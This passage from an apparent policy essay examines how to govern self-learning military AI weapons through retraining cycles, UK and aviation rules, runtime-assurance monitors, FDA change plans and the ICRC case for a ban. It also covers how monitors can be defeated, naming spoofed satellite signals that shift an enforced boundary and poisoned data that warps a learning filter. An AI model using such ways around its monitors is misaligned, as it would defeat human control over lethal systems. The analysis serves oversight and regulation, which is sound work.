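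1. Collect field data. Crews send back recordings, including those of vehicles the munition ignored, since a munition that kept only pictures of its targets would never show the developer the tanks it missed. The team logs where each picture came from, partly because the enemy may have staged some of them.
2. Label the pictures. People mark each vehicle as a tank or something else. This can be slow, and with a vehicle buried in tyres they may be unsure of the answer themselves. EASA expects developers to write and review rules for labelling, and lets them contract the work out if they set quality requirements for the supplier.
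3. Retrain. The developer mixes the new pictures with the old ones. A network that trains only on new examples can lose skills it had before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Rare but important cases, such as lorries carrying tyres, may need more than their natural share of the training data.
4. Run regression tests. A separate team checks the new version on old and new cases, using data that the developers have not trained on. Averages can mislead here. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 test images show tanks in snow. The old version gets 1,900 images right, including 90 of the snow images, and the new one gets 1,920 right but only 60 of the snow images. The overall score has gone up, and the munition has become much worse in winter.
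5. Update the assurance case. Engineers find every claim that relied on the old recogniser and replace the evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, organises the evidence around explicit claims for this sort of purpose and treats maintaining assurance as a phase of its own.
6. Approve. A named official compares the remaining risk with the risk accepted last time, and signs for a version number, a region of use and a list of known weaknesses.
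7. Distribute. Units load the update and check that it is genuine. Until the last unit has it, two versions are in service, and crews need to know which one they are launching.
8. Keep the old version for rollback. If version 15 starts attacking lorries, units can go back to version 14, whose faults they know. But version 14 can't find tanks under tyres, so the army gets its original problem back.

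The UK ministry warns that teams on continuous cycles often plan and code the next release while still testing and monitoring earlier ones. The hurry builds up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that gradually lower a design's quality and become harder to fix the longer they stay.

Retrained networks are also harder to recheck than ordinary software. If a programmer changes ten lines of the abort logic, testers can often work out which functions depend on those lines. Retraining can change millions of parameters, so training on a few hundred pictures of tyres may affect how the recogniser classifies an unrelated vehicle. The evidence for the abort link may remain valid from one version to the next, but testers will have to renew most of the evidence for the recogniser. Determining how many trials they need is a separate and difficult statistical problem.

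### What JSP 936 requires

JSP 936 applies to AI across British defence, from personnel software to weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended good practice. Each use of AI must receive an ethical risk rating, which combines the impact and likelihood of harm after controls are in place. The rating determines who approves that use.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
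|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The ministry's second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the committees on military requirements and investment |
| Moderate or Minor | The service or other large organisation that holds the budget, which may delegate |

The arrangement resembles American risk acceptance in that more senior people decide on more dangerous systems. But ethical risk is broader than the mishap risk in MIL-STD-882E, and includes unfair bias and psychological harm. The ministry left the detailed method to a second part of the directive, so the first part alone does not show how the munition would be classified. It does give special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons.

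Teams must assess ethical risk at the start of a project and again whenever material changes to its scope or outputs suggest that the overall risk has changed. Including outputs makes this a better trigger than the American test of intended targets, because a recogniser that starts labelling farm lorries as tanks has changed its outputs but not its intended targets. Someone still has to notice the change, and the directive says only that performance should be monitored at "an appropriate rate". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the ministry has not yet defined this duty in concrete terms.

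The text of JSP 936 doesn't support a rule that learning must stop before use, although it emphasises verification and version control. It expressly considers systems that will be "modified in-situ (e.g. through online learning)", and says that planning should include how to control this and keep confidence in the result. Its description of autonomous systems includes some that can change their own actions without human intervention, and one of its ethical principles covers harm that arises as systems learn. It also declines to require or advocate any particular lifecycle.

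The passage on online learning is only a "should". Other duties are compulsory and would apply to a self-learning weapon anyway:

- Teams must have procedures for keeping behaviour acceptable wherever they intend an AI to be modified.
- Where an AI is updated, they must test both its existing and its new behaviours.
- They must take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until the right level of the ministry has reviewed it.

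The testing duty is hard to reconcile with learning in flight, because nobody can run a regression test after each adjustment a recogniser makes while the munition is circling over a road. The drafters probably expected teams to find some other way of assuring online learning, since they would hardly have asked for a plan to control something they had already ruled out. A strict reader could still conclude that the directive amounts to a freeze. JSP 936 also lists adaptive behaviour among the things that make AI difficult to assure, and says that where such difficulties create too much risk, teams must not adopt AI at all. A British programme could therefore end up freezing its weapon because of a judgement about that particular weapon, even without a general ban on learning in use.

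Much of this is still an ambition. In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It asks organisations that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Its Defence AI Centre has since added a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised the handbook in 2026 and highlighted its message that teams must manage AI risks continuously over a system's life.

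### Civil aviation draws the line at online learning

Aviation regulators come much closer to a true freeze. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, quotes EASA as saying that its proposed rules do not permit continuous or online learning during operations "in certified environments". Learning would happen offline, and updates would go through a controlled and documented change process. The proposal, which EASA published in November 2025, is not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

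The industry's own standard takes the same approach. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been drafting joint guidance on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to non-adaptive models that learn offline from labelled examples, and present the exclusion of online learning as a way to limit risk. Once deployed, a model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. A 2024 NASA report on certification evidence also concentrates on static networks trained offline.

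Both bodies plan to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. In June, EASA (2026) added it to a proposed new issue of its guidance, and EUROCAE planned a study of the gaps for mid-2027. A program can practise millions of times in a simulator and then go into an aircraft with its parameters fixed, so these plans are not a move towards learning in service.

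Freezing a model before use is not enough on its own to satisfy aviation regulators. Aviation engineers grade functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially refuse machine learning in aircraft items at levels A and B, and the draft industry standard covers nothing more critical than level C. The grades don't transfer directly to weapons, because they measure danger to the aircraft and the people around it, but a function that decides which vehicle to destroy would presumably rank near the top of any comparable scale. An army that cites aviation in support of a frozen recogniser should acknowledge that aviation regulators would probably not yet allow one in such a dangerous role.

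EASA also has no authority over military aircraft, which European states regulate nationally. But in a 2025 paper, *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart examined how far its methods would carry over to military use, taking automatic target recognition and aerial refuelling as hypothetical cases. They suggest that defence may need further standards for mission criticality, robustness in combat and ethics.

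Their refuelling example shows how tightly engineers have to describe a frozen version. A camera on the tanker must find approaching F-15s and F-16s over sea or desert, in four kinds of light. The requirements even specify the mix of images in the main datasets: 30% show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% neither. Adding a third type of aircraft would presumably mean revising the requirements, collecting more images and repeating tests. A tanker fleet can accept that, because new receiving aircraft appear rarely and don't try to hide from the tanker. A freeze is a far greater handicap for a weapon than for an airliner, because enemy tank crews do try to hide.

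### NATO, Japan, India, Australia and REAIM

Other military frameworks are less specific about change after fielding. NATO has six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. De Cacqueray and colleagues note that the alliance reaffirmed them in its revised AI strategy of 2024. The reliability principle calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life cycle, and governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both apply to a weapon that changes, but neither requires learning to stop or specifies how much change requires new approval. A NATO review board has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI, which could supply that detail.

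Japan's Ministry of Defense issued guidelines in June 2025 on the responsible use of AI in defence equipment. They classify equipment as high or low risk and require legal, policy and technical reviews for high-risk projects. The guidelines are for research and development, so they suit the release cycle if the ministry treats each retrained version as new development. They give much less guidance on a recogniser that changes after delivery.

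India's armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging a system, which they could also apply to each new version. The principles themselves set no threshold for when a retrained weapon must be evaluated again.

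In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a "system of control" for them. Control builds up in stages, from legal review and design through testing and certification to evaluation after use. A version that no longer learns can pass through these stages in order. A weapon that learns during use would have changed since passing the earlier stages, and the general scheme leaves open whether it should repeat them.

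The international REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, have produced non-binding statements of principle. These favour safeguards and human responsibility but set out no procedure for retraining. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that attempts to define AI-powered weapons, at REAIM and elsewhere, have had little success in producing useful standards, and that certification procedures built for conventional systems offer little clarity on AI.

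These five give little direct support to the claim that learning must stop before use. They are compatible with stopping learning at that point, but also with many alternatives. The clearest precedents come from civil aviation, where the environment is more cooperative and regulators keep machine learning out of the most critical functions.

### Stale versions and overloaded approvers

A frozen model starts to go out of date before anyone uses it. Suppose that it takes 20 days to turn the last field recordings into a new version on the munition, and that the army issues a version every 30 days. The recogniser's newest data is then 20 days old when the version arrives and 50 days old just before the next one replaces it. In general, if a release takes *T* days to prepare and a new one comes out every *P* days, the age of the newest data runs from *T* to *T* + *P*. Releasing more often reduces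 *P*, but to reduce *T* the army has to label, test or approve faster. Whether 20 days is too long depends on how quickly the enemy changes its tactics.

An old version can fail badly. CSIS warns that a system that tested well may fail six months into operational use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

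This is a serious drawback, but it doesn't show that the weapon should learn by itself. Commanders can withdraw a munition whose AI is out of date or restrict it to places where it still works, and JSP 936 requires monitoring to check that the surroundings still match those for which the AI was approved. Learning on board would have to work better than these measures, and no public record of a fielded weapon shows whether it would.

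The burden on approvers is a harder objection to answer. A hypothetical ministry with 20 AI-enabled weapon types, each updated every two weeks, would have to review 520 versions a year, or ten a week. If each review takes one qualified person five days, the ministry would need about 12 full-time reviewers, not counting repeat reviews of versions that fail. Weekly updates would double that number.

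The twelve people would need an unusual combination of skills. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops with industry and other stakeholders, found that auditing an assurance case for an AI safety function takes a high level of expertise in both safety and data science. It also found a lack of objective criteria for deciding whether a case is acceptable, so two competent auditors may disagree about the same version. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that a range of factors limit the supply of assurance services. The ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles when it published JSP 936.

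Under this pressure, a ministry may combine several changes into one release, which slows adaptation and makes faults harder to trace. It may also shorten its reviews. If an official approves the year's two-hundredth version after a ten-minute review, investigators can still identify who approved it, but a crew can learn little about the weapon from that approval.

Repeating the tests can also weaken them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for a narrow setting can fit it too closely to its validation conditions, so that it does worse elsewhere. If developers keep adjusting the recogniser until it passes the same 2,000 images, its score will rise faster than its performance in the field. The remedy is to keep collecting test images that the developers have not seen, but this adds labelling work to every cycle and makes *T* longer.

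Software can do some of the work, especially replaying old missions and comparing the results with the previous version's. Senior officials could also delegate approval of routine retraining and handle only new targets, new regions or a marked rise in wrongful attacks. A person would still decide whether to approve each version, but senior officials would have to state beforehand which changes count as routine, how to test them and when a version must come back to them.

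## Allowing learning within limits approved in advance

A weapon could also keep learning in use if a mechanism that does not learn held it within fixed limits. Officials would approve the limits once instead of approving each new version of the software. The loitering munition's software might change every night, but the munition would still stay in its search area, stop searching on time and make no more than one attack.

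Engineers can enforce such limits through runtime assurance, in which an onboard monitor overrides the learning software when it is about to break a limit. Medical device regulators instead rely on a change plan, approved before release, that states what may change, how the developer must test each change, and what benefits and risks the changes bring. An army could use both, since a monitor reacts within a fraction of a second and a change plan governs updates over weeks or months.

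### How runtime assurance works

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An onboard system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the incident to introduce the general method, which has four parts:

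- The learning component proposes what to do next. In the F-16, the human pilot has this role.
- The monitor tracks the aircraft's state and predicts whether the proposed command would lead to danger.
- The backup is a simple behaviour that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as rolling level and pulling up.
- The switching rule passes the proposed command through if the monitor finds it safe, and otherwise gives control to the backup.

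F-16 pilots learn from every flight, but nobody recertifies the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) each time, because its protection does not depend on how the pilot flies. The case for self-learning weapons relies on the limits being similarly independent of the part that learns. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the part that proposes commands. An autopilot could therefore modify itself every night without invalidating the evidence for its limits, whereas a system frozen after training needs much of its evidence renewed each time it is retrained. They add that the method should increase confidence in a system, but that designers still need some confidence in the part it supervises.

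The safety condition uses two sets of states. The allowed states, *A*, are those in which the system is currently within its limits. A monitor can't rely on *A* alone because it includes states from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set of safe states, *S*, within *A*. If the backup takes over anywhere in *S*, the system stays in *S* for as long as the backup is in control.

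At each step, the monitor takes the current state *x* and the proposed command *u*, and uses a model of the vehicle, *F*, to predict the next state, *F*(*x*, *u*). The switching rule is:

- If *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*, carry out *u*.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup command.

If the model *F* is accurate and the system starts in *S*, it can never leave *S*. A command that passes the check leads to another state in *S*, and when a command fails, the backup keeps the system in *S* by definition. This is true whatever command *u* the learning component proposes.

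### Turning back before a boundary

Suppose the loitering munition must not cross a straight boundary. It flies at 50 metres per second, and its tightest safe turn has a radius, *R*, of 250 metres. The backup turns the munition away from the boundary and keeps it circling. Suppose also, for now, that there is no wind and the area has plenty of room for the circle.

The relevant state is the munition's distance from the boundary, *d*, and the angle between its path and the boundary, *θ*, which is 90 degrees if it is flying straight at the line. While it turns until it is parallel to the boundary, it gets closer by *R*(1 − cos *θ*). The safe states are therefore those in which

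*d* ≥ *R*(1 − cos *θ*).

Hobbs and colleagues derive the same condition for a vehicle with a turning radius of one unit. A sensible engineer would add a buffer, in this case 50 metres.

| Angle to the boundary | Distance the turn uses up | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (straight at it) | 250 m | 300 m |
| 60° | 125 m | 175 m |
| 30° | 33 m | 83 m |
| 0° (parallel) | 0 m | 50 m |

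The monitor checks ten times a second, and the munition covers 5 metres between checks. Suppose the munition is 306 metres from the boundary and heading straight for it, and the learning component proposes to carry on. The predicted distance is 301 metres, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check the predicted distance is 296 metres, so the backup takes over. The munition starts its turn at 301 metres and gets no closer than 51 metres to the boundary. A cruder monitor that intervened only when the munition was 5 metres from the boundary would let it overshoot by 245 metres.

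The result depends heavily on whether the model accounts for wind. If a steady wind of 10 metres per second blows towards the boundary, the head-on turn takes about 334 metres, and the munition in the example crosses the boundary by more than 30 metres. If it then keeps circling, the wind carries it further out. The buffer therefore has to be large enough for the strongest wind in which the munition may fly, and the backup has to steer the munition back into the area.

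Larger buffers can make a monitor over-cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules worked out in advance take little computation to run, but that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the underlying mathematics and become over-cautious when that mathematics is restrictive. Crews may lose patience with an over-cautious monitor. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and treated a pull-up as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still prevent a crash.

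Designers also have to decide when the learning component gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the munition is safe, it may steer straight for the boundary again, and control may switch back and forth between the learning component and the backup. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a reset by a human supervisor. Latching is probably the better choice for a weapon, because repeated attempts to leave the area suggest that the learning has gone wrong.

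The monitor can also fail. A boundary monitor relies on the munition's position, so an enemy who feeds it false satellite signals could shift the boundary it enforces without touching the learning software. Auto GCAS checks the systems that supply its data and does not act if one of them has failed. A munition would need a similar rule, and the obvious one is not to attack. The monitor's main advantage is that it can be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, sometimes by mathematical proof. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft.

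### Experiments with robots and aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people upload their own code to drive small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. Its operators don't try to verify the code. Instead, a safety filter alters commands that would make robots collide, changing them as little as possible. This is good evidence that a fixed filter can contain software nobody has inspected. But the task suits the method, because motion-capture cameras track each robot's position and a collision is easy to define.

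The best-known flights with machine-learning pilots used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, and are part of the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2023) reports that in August 2020 several AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Test flights of the real aircraft began in late 2022. According to DARPA's programme web page, *ACE*, dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 took place in 2023 and further demonstrations followed in 2024.

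The agents taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Before the dogfights, two pilots flew in the X-62A and switched between agents to compare them. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

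These accounts describe training in simulation and software changes made by the team, and none reports that an agent learned in flight. The X-62A is therefore a precedent for retraining a system often and testing each version in the air. It shows that engineers can change flight software quickly when other safeguards are in place.

The dogfight tests are weaker evidence for automatic monitors. Breaking Defense (2024) mentions fail-safes without describing how they worked, and reports DARPA's statement that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the test pilots had a safety switch but never needed it during the dogfights. That reflects well on the agents, but it means the dogfights did not test whether the pilots could have taken over in time, and a one-way munition has no pilot aboard to do so.

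### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with software that reads medical scans. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without asking again. The current recommendations for these plans, which have three parts, are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Officials explained the previous version in detail in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

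1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will put the change into effect, and whether it will reach every device or only some, for example those at one hospital. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
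3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. It compares every modified version with the original.

As with the re-approval test in Directive 3000.09, comparing each new version with the original catches slow decline. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built software that applies such a rule to a model for predicting sepsis. The original model caught 72.3% of cases and a later version caught 70.2%. The later version was above the fixed minimum of 66%, but it had fallen 2.1 points below the original when only 1.5 were permitted, so the software referred it to clinicians. The researchers had engineered the data to cause a decline, so the trial shows that the rule works as designed but does not show how often real models decline.

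Before releasing a change, a manufacturer checks whether the plan lists it, and then whether the work followed the protocol and met the pass marks. If so, the manufacturer records the change and releases it. Otherwise, it will usually need a new submission. The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The plan allows retraining to make the system faster as long as it stays as accurate, so a version that processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy can go straight into use. A version for a different dose of the drug needs a new submission, because the plan does not mention doses.

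On paper, the FDA's approach extends to devices that learn in use. Its December 2024 guidance expressly covered software that changes its own model automatically, or "continuous learning" (FDA, 2024). In the webinar, officials suggested that manufacturers set clear limits on the range of such updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

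Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found change plans for 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Afdideh and colleagues write that devices with such plans are generally locked after authorisation, which means they don't learn in use. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the developers of one locked device, Fibresolve, retrained it under its plan. Fibresolve helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original accuracy targets on patients whose data the developers had not used for training, and do no worse than the old version in each subgroup.

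There is no well-documented case of the FDA clearing a device that keeps learning in use under such a plan, though one may exist, since public summaries of these devices omit a lot. China's regulator has taken the opposite position and requires algorithms to stay locked in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

An army could write a similar plan for the munition. The plan might allow retraining to find the same types of tank under new camouflage, provided that the rate of wrongful attacks on civilian vehicles does not exceed the original rate. Adding lorry-mounted rocket launchers would need new approval because they are a new type of target. The army could also set an expiry date for the approval. Such a plan would reduce the work of senior officials, who would review it once while a test team checked each update against it.

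The mechanism covers only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate at submission, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes in discussing plans to adopt it in Europe. A plan that lists nets, branches and tyres will not cover a new form of camouflage. Listing "any camouflage" would cover it, but so vaguely that officials could hardly assess the risk in advance. Manufacturers of medical devices have an easier task because diseases don't deliberately adapt to defeat a scanner. The medical precedent also comes from less dangerous uses, since every machine-learning device that the FDA authorised in 2024 was in its moderate-risk class.

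### What a fixed monitor can't check

Runtime assurance works when a monitor can measure what it limits. This is possible for several of the limits on a munition, but not for the most important one.

| Limit | What the monitor must know | Can a simple, fixed monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Airspeed | Yes |
| Area | Position and heading | Yes, while navigation works |
| Time | The time since launch | Yes |
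| Ammunition | The number of attacks so far | Yes |
| Attack only tanks | What the camera is looking at | Only as reliably as its own recogniser |
| Attack only lawful targets | What the object is, and the circumstances | No |

The first four limits are useful. A group of 100 munitions with one warhead each can make at most 100 wrongful attacks, and an area limit can keep them away from towns. But a munition can stay within all four limits and still hit a farm lorry carrying tyres. The hazard therefore remains Catastrophic in severity under MIL-STD-882E, although the limits can lower its probability.

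Instruments can measure speed and position, but the munition has to infer from an image whether a vehicle is a tank, and it does so with the same recogniser that is learning. Judging whether an attack is lawful requires more than recognising a tank, because a tank whose crew is surrendering looks much like one whose crew is fighting, and the law treats them very differently.

Engineers could give the monitor its own recogniser. A frozen recogniser would miss the tyre-covered tanks that the learning recogniser has learnt to find, so the monitor would block the attacks for which the army wanted learning. If the monitor's recogniser also learns, the monitor is no longer fixed and needs the same assurance as the component it supervises. Either way, engineers could prove only that the munition never attacks anything the monitor labels civilian, which does not rule out attacks on civilians the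 monitor misidentifies.

A second recogniser can still reduce errors, but it is hard to predict by how much. Suppose each recogniser mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about 1 vehicle in 10,000, but if both had learnt from similar pictures and mistook the same lorries for tanks, the figure could be close to 1 in 100. The two would probably share fewer mistakes if one used a different kind of sensor, such as radar.

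Statistical monitoring, which looks for unusual patterns over many decisions, may reveal that a recogniser has gone wrong. But it cannot give the same guarantee as the boundary monitor, because the first wrong decision may kill someone before a pattern appears.

### Restricting what the weapon may learn

Supporters of this approach can accept that a fixed monitor can't assess targets and still let other parts of the weapon learn. The most cautious version confines learning to flight control. The autopilot learns to cope with gusts or a damaged wing, while the target recogniser stays frozen. Runtime assurance covers the flying, where it works best. Such a munition is not strictly a self-learning weapon, because how it selects and engages targets stays fixed.

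Flying and target recognition are hard to separate completely, though. If the autopilot learns to fly low to avoid air defences, the camera will see vehicles from the side, while the recogniser may have been tested on pictures taken from above. If it learns to save power by riding the warm air over roads, it will take the munition past more civilian traffic. A fixed monitor can deal with much of this by keeping altitude and camera angle within the tested range and restricting flight along roads, but only if the designers have anticipated these effects.

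A bolder version lets the weapon learn about targets, but only in ways that rule out attacks. The munition keeps its frozen, approved recogniser and adds a filter that learns. It attacks only if the recogniser labels the vehicle a tank and the filter does not veto the attack. Whatever the filter learns, the new munition will attack only on pictures on which the approved munition would also have attacked. The monitor only has to confirm that the frozen recogniser labelled the vehicle a tank, so it doesn't need to be able to recognise tanks itself. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, makes a similar legal distinction between learning to spot civilians better and learning to loosen preset limits.

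This guarantee is stronger than anything else available for learning about targets, but it applies to each picture, not to each mission. If the approved munition usually passes 2 civilian vehicles before it finds a tank, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly attacking each, there will be about 2 wrongful attacks in 10,000 missions, the rate in the earlier simulation. If the filter then learns to veto most real tanks, perhaps because the enemy has poisoned its data, but gets no better at vetoing civilian vehicles, the munition will search for longer. If it passes 12 civilian vehicles, the rate rises to about 12 in 10,000. Under the American scale, the probability moves from Remote to Occasional and the risk from Serious to High, even though the filter has only prevented attacks. A fixed limit on search time would largely solve this.

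Holding fire also has to be safe. It usually is for a loitering munition, because the crew loses only a target and perhaps a drone. But a ship's gun that learns not to fire at certain incoming missiles may get its own crew killed, so restricting its use of force can't serve as a safe backup.

The larger drawback is that a filter which can only veto targets will never find a tank covered with tyres if the frozen recogniser has missed it. The filter can usefully learn in the field to leave farm lorries alone, but teaching the munition to attack anything its approved version would have ignored still requires a new recogniser, tested and approved separately.

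## Prohibiting weapons that keep learning

Fixed limits can keep a munition inside its search area, but they can't guarantee that it will attack only tanks if its target recogniser is still learning. Some governments and humanitarian organisations conclude that armies should not use such weapons. Most of them want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot foresee. They see learning during use as one thing that makes effects unforeseeable, but few single it out.

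### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting their targets, area and time of operation. Laurent Gisel, an ICRC official, stressed that the organisation was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under human supervision could probably stay in service.

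ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases its legal reasoning on the customary ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. An accurate weapon can still fail this test if its software is opaque. The ICRC compares using a weapon to firing blind when users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will attack.

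Learning heightens the concern because the weapon's functioning can change after an attack has begun. The ICRC concludes that weapons based on such machine learning "would likely be indiscriminate by nature". Its proposed ban covers weapons designed so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ban does not mention learning, and someone would still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

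Lawyers dispute when an attack begins. In the ICRC's view, it begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, if the loitering munition searches for six hours before it dives, anything it learns in those hours changes its behaviour during an attack. The commander must also judge, at launch, whether every strike the munition might make during that time would be lawful.

The ICRC treats learning between attacks more leniently than learning during an attack. It says that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets, which implies that some weapons could pass the new review. On this view, a target recogniser that retrains overnight might be lawful if people check it before its next use, but there is no time to check one that changes between a munition's launch and its dive.

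### From foresight to a ban

The case for prohibition has three steps:

1. A commander may launch an attack only if they can foresee its effects well enough to judge whether it is lawful.
2. A weapon that learns after approval may behave in ways that no commander, tester or lawyer has examined.
3. A later review may prevent further harm, but it cannot supply the missing foresight for attacks the weapon has already made.

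Suppose a commander launches the munition at six in the morning. At nine, its heat sensor finds tank engines under piles of tyres, and the recogniser adjusts itself to look for tyres. At eleven, it attacks a farm lorry carrying tyres. The commander had judged the attack lawful based on the recogniser as it was at launch, when it would have ignored the lorry.

The law cannot demand perfect foresight. Artillery officers don't know exactly where each shell will land, but they know from trials how widely shells scatter. Tests of a recogniser that no longer learns can similarly measure its rate of wrongful attacks. The ICRC is sceptical about relying on probabilities for complex swarms, whose behaviour can emerge from interactions between many drones. Applying that scepticism to every weapon would rule out much ordinary artillery. A narrower objection, to relying on probabilities for weapons that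 keep learning, is convincing because a measured probability helps a commander only if it describes the weapon they are about to launch, and learning can make it out of date.

Learning makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee, but how much harder depends on what the weapon may learn. The commander's main assurance is that the weapon will not start attacking new kinds of things. That assurance holds if the part that learns is a filter that can only veto attacks, but not if it is a recogniser that can learn new targets.

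No review can undo an attack, whatever the weapon, but people can examine a frozen program before its first attack. Suppose an army flies 100 missions a day with munitions that learn overnight, and reviews what they have learnt once a week. Just after a review, a night's learning raises the rate of wrongful attacks from 2 in 10,000 missions to 10 in 10,000. The army will fly 700 missions before the next review, and should expect 0.7 wrongful attacks instead of 0.14.

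Daily reviews would reduce the number of unreviewed missions to 100, and a review before every release would reduce it to zero. Following the argument would therefore mean doing much the same as approving each frozen version. A treaty would make the practice binding, so an official under pressure could not waive it.

### Mines and blinding lasers

The ICRC describes landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because a person or vehicle sets them off without a decision by the user. States agreed restrictions on them in 1980 and tightened these in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. In 1997, most states decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. This history is a reason not to rely on precautions that troops must maintain in wartime. It is less relevant to learning, since a mine's mechanism stays the same and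 the danger depends on who steps on it.

Blinding lasers are a closer precedent. States banned them in 1995, before any army had fielded them, and the ICRC counts the ban among the most successful disarmament efforts for that reason. Supporters of a ban on self-learning weapons can argue that states still have the same opportunity, since no such weapon in the field is well documented. The 1995 ban also covered only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could still use lasers for other purposes. A ban on learning could likewise prohibit one function and leave other uses of machine learning alone.

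### Campaigners and China

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and for restrictions on other autonomous systems (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A weapon that rewrites its own recogniser would be an obvious candidate for a ban on the grounds that humans cannot meaningfully control it. Many states favour a similar combination of prohibitions and regulations, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. At an online consultation in January 2026, one delegation said that a future instrument should prohibit unpredictable systems (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026).

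China has come closest to naming learning itself. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concern it:

- lethality
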